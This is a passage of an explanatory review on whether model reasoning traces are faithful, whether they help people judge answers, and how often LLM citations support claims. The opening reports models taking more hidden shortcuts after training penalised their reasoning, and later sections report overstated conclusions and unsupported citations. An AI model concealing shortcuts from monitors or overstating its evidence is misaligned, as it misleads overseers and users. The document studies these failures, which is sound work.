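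If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, from 100 to 126, the unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46 and the mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a small improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts overall. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning is the likely cause of the decline in mentions.

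Like Google, Anthropic has made this mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such training can make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional. Future models could also inherit the problem if their initial training uses reasoning from affected models. Users can't tell from a trace whether this kind of training has shaped it.

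### Problems that can't be solved without steps

The main reply to these findings is that most of the tests use influences too simple to require reasoning. A model can take in "the answer is (A)" in a single pass, without needing to write anything about it. If a problem needs more sequential steps than a single pass allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them.

METR tested this with hard mathematics problems that the models got wrong on their own. The answers were whole numbers, which made guessing impractical. METR then added clues, ranging from trivial to complicated. One clue, a record of a change to a program, gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002, so a model had to count 54 characters and add them to get 4,056. METR sorted the clues by how well each model could work them out without writing anything.

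When using a clue required written steps, METR found only three responses out of 21,272 in which the model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is less strict than Anthropic's. For example, given the clue "7 + 8 × 2", a model passes if it writes that it saw 8 times 2 in a dream, gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23, because the calculation is visible even though the story about its origin is false. When METR counted a response as faithful only if it mentioned the clue, models weren't reliably faithful even on complicated clues.

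Such traces can still reveal that a model used a clue. METR had OpenAI's o3 read the problem and the response, but not the clue, and judge whether the model had really solved the problem. o3 flagged 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and 3.8% of those that didn't. That is very good when about half the responses use clues. But if only 10 in 1,000 did, o3 would flag nearly all 10 along with about 38 others, so only about one in five flagged responses would have used a clue.

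METR's result is limited because the researchers had to use an unnatural prompt to get enough cases where models relied on the clues, and that prompt may also have made models mention the clues more often. The argument implies that the information must be in the text, but a person may not be able to understand it, as METR acknowledges. The argument also applies to fewer problems as models get better at answering without written reasoning.

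Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. A model's computation is spread over many layers and positions, so any readable account has to leave things out. On questions that require several linked facts, many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures, including more than half of them for some models. Models also mentioned the hint much more often when they were allowed to generate more text.

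Incomplete reasoning can be informative, but some omissions matter more than others. If a model adds two long numbers without writing down the carries, the reader loses nothing important. But if a user says "I think it's D, but please check" and the model chooses D because of that remark, reasoning that doesn't mention the remark's influence makes the answer look like independent confirmation. The user would then be more confident in D without having learned anything new about the question.

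### Faithfulness and trust in the answer

Written reasoning can accurately show how a model reached a wrong answer. If a model works out 7 + 8 × 2 by adding first, writes 15 × 2 = 30 and answers 30, its reasoning may show exactly how it made the mistake. A model can also give a correct answer with an explanation that played no part in producing it. For example, it may recognise at once that an iPhone doesn't belong at Iwo Jima and only then write an explanation.

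After accounting for differences between models and between tasks, Han and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's accuracy and the faithfulness of its account of how it reached an answer. A high benchmark score is therefore no reason to believe that account, nor does a faithful account give much reason to think the answer is right.

Faithfulness matters less when the reader can check that the argument proves the answer. A complete and valid proof establishes its conclusion even if the model guessed the conclusion first and found the proof afterwards. But when a model recommends one of three job candidates, its reasons can all be true without showing that the choice is right, because it could have given equally true reasons for another candidate. The reader then has to trust that the stated reasons decided the choice, and the hint tests give reason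 to doubt that.

In such cases, the user learns more by changing the question than by reading the reasoning more closely. They can start a new conversation and leave out their own opinion, reverse the order of the candidates, or ask whether Y is bigger than X instead of whether X is bigger than Y. If the answer changes when it shouldn't, the original reasoning left something out. Consistent answers rule out only the influence the user varied, and they can still be wrong.

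## Do people judge answers better when they can read the reasoning?

Reading a model's reasoning usually makes people more willing to accept its answer. It does much less to help them tell right answers from wrong ones, unless the reasoning also makes the answer easier to check.

### What to measure

A good test of whether reasoning helps people judge answers is how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Surveys of trust can't show this, because people may rely on a system they don't trust. Jaidka and Cai (2026), in *Why we believe chatbots*, cite a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in which two thirds used AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it. More trust would also be no improvement if people trusted wrong answers more by the same amount.

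Suppose a reader judges 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and an explanation makes the reader 15 percentage points more likely to accept either kind.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40% |
| Answer and explanation | 75 | 55 | 20 | 42% |

The reader judges 120 of the 200 answers correctly with or without the explanation, so the explanation hasn't helped. If the model were right 80% of the time, the same change would raise the share of correct judgments from 60% to 69%, but the reader could reach 80% by accepting all the answers without reading them.

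### Traces, summaries and explanations compared

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge whether a model's answers were right on problems that most of them couldn't solve. Each participant saw eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

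There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers. The others also saw one of the following:

- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini
- a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was right, written by DeepSeek-V3
- a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

False trust, in the last column, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

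| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right from wrong. Their figures don't support this well. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, which they attribute to participants' limited knowledge. People who saw summaries or two-sided explanations accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points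 and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it helped people tell the two apart as well as the two-sided explanation did. Only the post-hoc explanation made people accept more wrong answers.

Many of these differences could be due to chance. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, which gives a standard error of about 5 points, or 7 for the difference between two groups. The two-sided explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points, which is about one standard error. The apparent advantage of the full trace over no explanation (a difference of 21.0 points, compared with 6.2) is only about one and a half standard errors. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these results.

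The two-sided explanation may also work partly by making people warier in general. In one example from the study, the answer is right, and the case against it lists mistakes someone might make, such as getting −1 for an integral that equals 1. Only readers who can do the integral can tell whether this objection applies.

Participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, but their sense of understanding was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. They said yes for 83.0% of the post-hoc explanations, which a different model had written, and for 56.5% of the actual traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, but only 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct.

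A larger experiment found that explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people each answered eight yes/no questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. Without an explanation or sources, participants accepted 67.2% of the right answers and 78.2% of the wrong ones. They did worse than chance because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised acceptance to 78.2% for right answers and 82.8% for wrong ones. The increase was larger for right answers, but the paper doesn't report this difference as significant.

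Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When the answer was wrong, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask one if they saw only the answer, compared with 27.6% if they also saw an explanation. Links to sources, shown without an explanation, did more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Acceptance rose to 73.4% for right answers and fell to 68.2% for wrong ones.

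### Length, tone and agreement

The length of an explanation can affect readers' confidence even when the extra words add nothing useful. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation and then estimate the probability that its answer was right. The estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored 0.75 to 0.78.

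The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest responses gave only an answer and a level of certainty, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with long explanations, but no better at telling which were correct. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest responses.

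People did respond to the stated level of certainty. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants' estimates better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A short statement of doubt that matches this probability may be more useful than a long argument, provided the probability helps predict whether the answer is right.

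Readers may also overlook errors in reasoning that leads to a conclusion they like. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this by showing 800 people one moral situation each, in a picture and a short text. A model judged the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable and gave its reasoning. In most cases, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

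| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to report an error (correlation −0.29). Those who missed a planted error agreed almost as much (4.08) as people whose explanation had none, while those who noticed it agreed much less (3.30).

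The correlation is modest, and Park and colleagues stress that it doesn't show that agreement makes people less attentive. Noticing an error could instead make people agree less, since it is a good reason to doubt the verdict. Participants also answered the question about errors before giving their ratings, so what they found could easily have affected those ratings.

Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice, and also the most common error in unaltered explanations from six models. Some readers may have thought a missing step was too obvious to mention. But a reader who fills in the step without noticing is no longer checking the argument the model wrote.

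Park and colleagues also varied the tone by adding words such as "might" or "definitely". People reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the wording was hedged and 40.5% when it was confident, while agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include explanations without planted errors, where reporting an error is a mistake. A confident tone may therefore make people less likely to report an error whether or not there is one, without making them worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning.

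### The cost of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations often disappoint because they improve decisions only to the extent that they help the reader verify the answer. The paper counts decisions as improved only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. If the AI is more accurate than the person, an explanation can raise the person's accuracy simply by encouraging blind acceptance, but blind acceptance can't raise it above the AI's own accuracy.

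Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which takes much less work than searching for a path. This check works even if the AI found the exit another way, just as a proof can be valid however it was found. By contrast, a complete list of the weights in a large statistical model would be a faithful account of its calculation, but nobody could use it to check a decision by hand.

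Cheap checking can make even a poor AI useful. In Fok and Weld's example, a person who classifies 80% of images correctly gets help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the explanations let the person recognise every right answer, and the person works alone on the rest, their expected accuracy is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

which is better than either manages alone.

What counts as a check depends on the question. If a path crosses a wall, the AI's argument fails, but another path may still exist. A valid path to one of three exits doesn't show which exit is nearest. A sentence from a trusted biography can confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighting the enthusiastic phrases in a film review doesn't confirm that the review is positive, because the critic may go on to pan the film.

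Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 earlier results. In 24 of them, the explanation didn't allow verification. The person and the AI together did better than either alone in only three of these, and in those three they also did so without the explanation. In the other five results, the explanation did allow verification, and the person and the AI together always did better than either alone. But Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. A stronger test would vary how much effort checking takes and keep the rest of the task the same.

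Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Participants had to work out which of four exits was the true one, and a simulated AI suggested an answer that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

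Highlighting the path made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. It made no clear difference in 10-by-10 mazes, as the researchers had predicted, since these were easy to solve unaided. They had expected a benefit in 25-by-25 mazes but didn't find one.

In a second experiment, the AI gave the path in words, such as "left, up, right". These directions contained the same information as the highlighting, but people had to trace the route themselves. In both the medium and the large mazes, people accepted more wrong suggestions with written directions than with highlighting. Further analysis found no difference between written directions and no explanation at all. This is good evidence that the effort of checking matters, at least when each wrong answer comes with a visible error, such as a path that goes through a wall. A model's argument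 for a wrong answer may not contain an error that is as easy to spot.

The layout of written reasoning can also affect how well people judge answers. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, showed 125 university students solutions to grade-school word problems. Some saw plain text, while others saw the same steps as highlighted text they could page through, lines of simple code, or a diagram. Students correctly judged whether the solution was right 73.5% of the time with plain text and 85.6% with the diagram.

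These scores are a poor measure of how well students could tell right solutions from wrong ones, because nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error. A student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%, higher than any group. How often students found the exact wrong step is more informative, because they couldn't do this just by being suspicious. They found it 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% with the diagram. But Zhou and colleagues had no group that saw only the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether checking the steps worked better than solving these easy problems from scratch.

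Real reasoning traces are usually much harder to follow than these short solutions. In *When the Chain Breaks*, a 2026 study of how people diagnose errors in reasoning traces, participants described the traces as too long and repetitive. Several couldn't connect the conclusions to the premises when the model corrected itself or branched off. Going back over its work can help a model recover from a mistake, but it also gives the reader more to check.

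People can also misread how the steps are connected. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested whether one step depended on another by removing the earlier step and checking whether the later one changed. The connections people perceived didn't match the ones this test found.

### Expert readers

Experts should find some explanations easier to check, because they can compare each step with what they know. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. Some worked without AI, and others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with a chain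 of thought.

Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI and 7.2 points higher than with the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists spot GPT-4's errors.

The evidence for that explanation is mixed. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote a chain of thought and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, so the radiologists who saw the chain of thought had better advice. Radiologists followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with a chain of thought, and between 25% and 31% of the wrong plain diagnoses. The reasoning therefore didn't make them noticeably better at rejecting errors, though they did accept more of the right diagnoses. The chain of thought still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but it had no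 significant benefit on the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats.

The list of five diagnoses had a clearer drawback, because radiologists followed its top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases when that diagnosis was wrong. The lists were about as long as the chains of thought, so length alone doesn't explain this. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options may discourage physicians from considering others. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so no format met Fok and Weld's standard that a person and an AI together should do better than either could alone.

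### Checks that readers don't make

An easy check helps only if the reader does it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil. The explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which put Brazil's share at only about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People still accepted the wrong answer in 69.7% of these cases, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

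Vasconcelos and colleagues explain such behaviour by proposing that people check an answer when the expected benefit seems worth the effort. Designers can try to make people check, for instance by having them wait before they see an explanation. In an earlier experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, such measures made people accept fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer right ones.

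## What can a reader check with cited evidence, and how often does it hold up?

A reader can check whether a cited source exists, whether it is reliable, whether it contains the quoted words, and whether those words support the claim. Models that can search the web or read supplied documents rarely cite sources that don't exist, and the strongest models quote almost perfectly. But the quoted passage often doesn't support the whole claim. How often this happens depends heavily on how strictly the checker defines support.

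### What each check establishes

An evidence span is an exact passage, with its precise location in a source, that a model cites to support one claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an answer by Claude Opus 5 about a pregnant patient. The claim was that she should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting from 12 weeks' gestation, to lower her risk of preeclampsia. The span was a clinical guideline's recommendation to counsel patients about the benefits of 81 mg of aspirin a day for reducing that risk.

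A program can confirm that the guideline exists and search it for the quoted words (an exact string match). Deciding whether the quoted span supports the claim takes judgement. A span supports a claim if someone who reads only the span would have to accept the claim. This span gives the dose and purpose but not the starting date, so it supports only part of the claim. The date may still be right, and the guideline may give it elsewhere.

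| Check | How to do it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | A program looks up the link or identifier | It may be the wrong work |
| The source contains the quoted words | A program searches the text for them | The words may not bear on the claim |
| The words support the claim | A person or a model compares the two | The source may be mistaken or out of date |
| The source is reliable | Someone judges its methods and standing | Other reliable sources may disagree |

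Even the string match involves choices. A strict match rejects a genuine quotation if a single capital letter has changed, so Zhang and colleagues also accepted quotations with small formatting differences or an ellipsis in the middle. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate from 44.8% to 69.0%. Accepting an ellipsis is riskier than ignoring capitals, because the omitted words might include a "not" or an important condition.

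### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of claims supported by their citations, out of all claims that need a citation. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their claim.

Suppose an answer makes five claims and has six citations. Three claims each have one citation, which supports the claim. The fourth has two citations, only one of which supports it. The fifth has one citation, which doesn't support it. Four of the five claims are supported, so recall is 80%. Four of the six citations support their claims, so precision is 67%. If the model deleted the two citations that don't support their claims, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 80%.

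Precision is harder to define when a claim needs several sources to support it. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) describes the rule in ALCE, a widely used benchmark. A citation counts as irrelevant if it can't support the claim alone and removing it doesn't change whether the remaining citations support the claim.

Suppose a model claims that Mont Blanc is higher than the Matterhorn, and cites one source for Mont Blanc's height and two for the Matterhorn's. Neither Matterhorn citation supports the claim alone, and the other two citations would still support it if either were removed, so the rule counts both as irrelevant and precision is only one third. The 2024 paper proposes a rule that would count all three as relevant.

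### Sources that don't exist

A link that doesn't open may be invented, or it may have led to a real page that has since disappeared. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) separated the two by looking up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counting a link as invented if the archive had no copy.

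Rao and colleagues tested eight models with web search and two deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. Between 5% and 18% of the links were dead, and between 3% and 13% counted as invented. Google's research agent had the highest rates, with 18.5% dead and 13.3% invented. OpenAI's had 10.1% dead links, but about two thirds of these led to pages that had once existed. Rao and colleagues call their figures for invented links lower bounds, but a dead link to a real page also counts as invented if the web archive never saved that page, which pushes the estimate up.

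Invented links seem to be rarer in everyday conversations. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that only 1% to 2% of the cited links were invented.

Dead links are also easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links it had flagged. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visits.

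A citation can give a real identifier that belongs to the wrong work. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tested research agents on biomedical questions, used a model to check their citations. The model classified 13.0% of 4,545 PubMed identifiers and 20.3% of 231 clinical-trial numbers as pointing to the wrong paper or trial. Answers with such a citation were about as likely as other answers to be properly grounded in evidence, and many also cited a source that did support the answer.

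Invented references are appearing more often in published research. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. It also describes a study estimating that about 147,000 such references appeared in four collections of papers in 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. Readers can't tell from a false reference alone whether a model wrote it, but the timing is consistent with the spread of AI writing tools. These cases also show that authors and reviewers often skip the easiest check, which is whether the cited work exists.

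### Links, exact spans and when the model cites

A citation that gives the exact location of a passage saves the reader from searching a long document for it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Citations API, a service for software developers, returns the character positions of the cited passage in the source. Software can then copy the passage directly from the document, so the quotation will be accurate, though it may still be the wrong passage.

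A model can cite as it writes, or it can write first and add citations afterwards. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, compared several methods using two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B:

- They asked the model to copy a supporting passage after each claim.
- They used constrained decoding, which blocked any token that would depart from the source while the model was quoting.
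- They let the model quote freely, and software then replaced each inexact quotation with the closest passage in the cited document.
- They had the model write an answer without citations, and software then searched for sentences to support it.

The scores below measure how well the citations match the documents and passages in an answer key. They combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The last row is for Gemma and the others are for Qwen.

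| Method | General questions: document | General questions: passage | Biomedical questions: document | Biomedical questions: passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to quote | 33.9 | 12.8 | 58.1 | 6.2 |
| Constrained decoding | 74.6 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 17.4 |
| Quotations corrected afterwards | 81.0 | 61.9 | 49.3 | 24.2 |
| Answer first, then search | 93.7 | 75.1 | 47.4 | 16.8 |

Adding citations afterwards did best on the general questions, but those questions came with an average of only 1.6 documents, which made the right one easy to find. The biomedical questions came with five, and no method in the table found the right passages reliably. The results also depended on the model. On the biomedical questions, Gemma scored 28.8 for passages when asked to quote and 20.9 when software corrected its quotations. Onweller and colleagues also cite a comparison by Saxena and colleagues (2025) that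 found a trade-off between how many claims receive a citation and how often the citations are correct.

### Whether the passage supports the claim

Larger models quote accurately without such help. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and asked 222 questions answerable from the guidelines. The models had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. A program checked the quotations, and the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether they supported all, part or none of the claim.

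The table gives results for five of the models, as percentages of all their claims. For the last column, the judge also looked for the missing evidence in the guideline sections the model had read.

| Model | Has an accurate quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
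| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Claude Opus 5 scores almost perfectly when partial support counts, but poorly when full support is required. Of its 401 claims that lacked full support, 347 contained an extra detail that the quotation didn't cover, like the 12 weeks in the aspirin example. In most of the others, the model overstated the strength of a recommendation or applied it to too broad a group of patients. Claude Opus 5 wrote more long sentences than GPT-5.4, so its quotations had more to support, but it also did worse on sentences of similar length.

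The last column suggests that the guidelines did support most of these claims and that the model had quoted too little. The 37.1% therefore measures how much a reader can verify from the quotations alone, not how much is true. Two authors also judged 70 cases and mostly agreed with the model judge.

Reports based on the open web are a harder test. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models research 130 questions and write reports with links. A program extracted each link and the text it was meant to support, then tested whether the link opened. A model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the text and whether it supported the facts stated there. The table below is sorted by factual support.

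| Model | Questions with a usable cited report | Links that work | Pages on topic | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
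| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

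Excluding the three open models (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B), more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of claims had support. A reader who only checked that the link opened a relevant page would miss most of the problems.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make. The share of claims with support fell as the limit rose:

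| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 45.9% | 43.0% | 38.0% | 35.5% | 37.2% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 74.4% | 69.2% | 61.2% | 61.7% | 58.7% | 57.9% |

The proportions of working links and on-topic pages stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that models get more facts wrong when they have to combine too many sources. This is plausible, but the tables give no margins of error or citation counts, and a figure like 78.6% could come from as few as 14 citations. Reports based on more searches may also contain more sentences that combine several sources, which the scoring method penalizes.

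### Why the rates differ so much

Other tests find more support. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured a citation precision of 87.6% for AI-Q, an open-source research agent from Nvidia, on questions from one of the two collections that Onweller and colleagues used. The systems differ, but so do the rules. Several choices by Onweller and colleagues lower the rate:

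- The judge counted a claim as unsupported if it was uncertain.
- A citation at the end of a passage applied to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the model meant it only for the last one.
- The judge compared each source with the text separately, so a sentence that took one fact from each of two sources could fail with both.
- The researchers fetched the pages again, and a page may have changed since the model read it. Hirsch and colleagues used the text that the agent had retrieved.

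*Cited but Not Verified* was written entirely by employees of PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consulting firm that doesn't develop any of the models. They adjusted their model judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people.

How often claims hold up also depends on which sources are counted. In the donated conversations that Amani and colleagues studied and in their own tests, the citation right after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases. Other claims had support from a citation elsewhere in the response. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims had support only from search results that the response didn't cite. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any page the search returned, and these claims were the least accurate on average. A reader who opens only the nearest link can't tell an unsupported claim from the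 smaller fault of a misplaced citation.

Model judges also make mistakes. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested them on legal citations and found that they accepted pages that were on the right topic but didn't support the claim, and sometimes invented reasons why a page supported a claim. A stricter prompt raised the share of difficult bad citations that GPT-4.1 caught in legal briefs from 51.5% to 87.0%, but also raised the share of good citations it wrongly rejected from 16.1% to 30.8%.

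Suppose 100 of 1,000 citations are bad in this way. With the original prompt, the judge would reject about 52 of them and 145 good ones. With the stricter prompt, it would reject 87 bad ones and 277 good ones. With either prompt, only about a quarter of the rejections would be right, so a person would still have to review them.

### Conclusions that go beyond the sources

A conclusion can be misleading even if each of its citations gives it some support. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call a claim smoothed if it meets three conditions:

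- It is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence.
- Some of the evidence supports at least part of it.
- As a whole, it is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

One report concluded that generating images from discrete tokens looked more promising than an approach centred on the image generator Stable Diffusion. It cited a paper in which people preferred a token-based model to a version of Stable Diffusion, but a table in the same paper shows that the token-based model scored lower on an automatic test.

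To measure smoothing, the researchers had one model search all of a report's cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and had another model look for limits and counter-evidence. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, with 3 or more meaning that it was materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, the judge rated as materially misleading 23% to 32% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, 45% to 54% from Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% from Gemini Deep Research. These rates are uncertain, since a human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored that high.

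One likely cause is that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, they relied mostly on excerpts from the search results, which can leave out a study's limitations. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of their claims to the evidence, the share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Making only one of these changes helped much less.

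Errors can also arise as information passes between the parts of a research agent. In many systems, a searcher collects and summarises pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. Hirsch and colleagues traced the faulty sentences in reports from three open-source systems back through these stages. They distinguished four kinds of error:

- The stage writes something that its input doesn't support.
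- It relies on input that had no citation.
- It leaves out the citation.
- It cites only some of the sources the claim needs.

The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 52.6% in MS-Agent's and all of them in TrajectoryKit's. In AI-Q's reports, 70% of the orchestrator's errors involved citations and the rest were unsupported statements.

These figures probably understate how much earlier stages contribute to the errors. The tracing works backward from the finished report and stops at the first faulty stage, so it doesn't count an earlier error behind the same sentence. When Hirsch and colleagues sampled each stage separately, they found mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences written by AI-Q's researcher and 30.9% of those written by its orchestrator. Stages that worked on one document at a time made mistakes in only 1% to 15% of cases.

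Giving AI-Q's orchestrator excerpts from the sources instead of the researcher's notes raised citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%, with no loss in report quality. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall by about as much. The standard errors for recall were 3 to 4 points, so some of the gain in recall could be due to chance.

### Citations chosen to fit the answer

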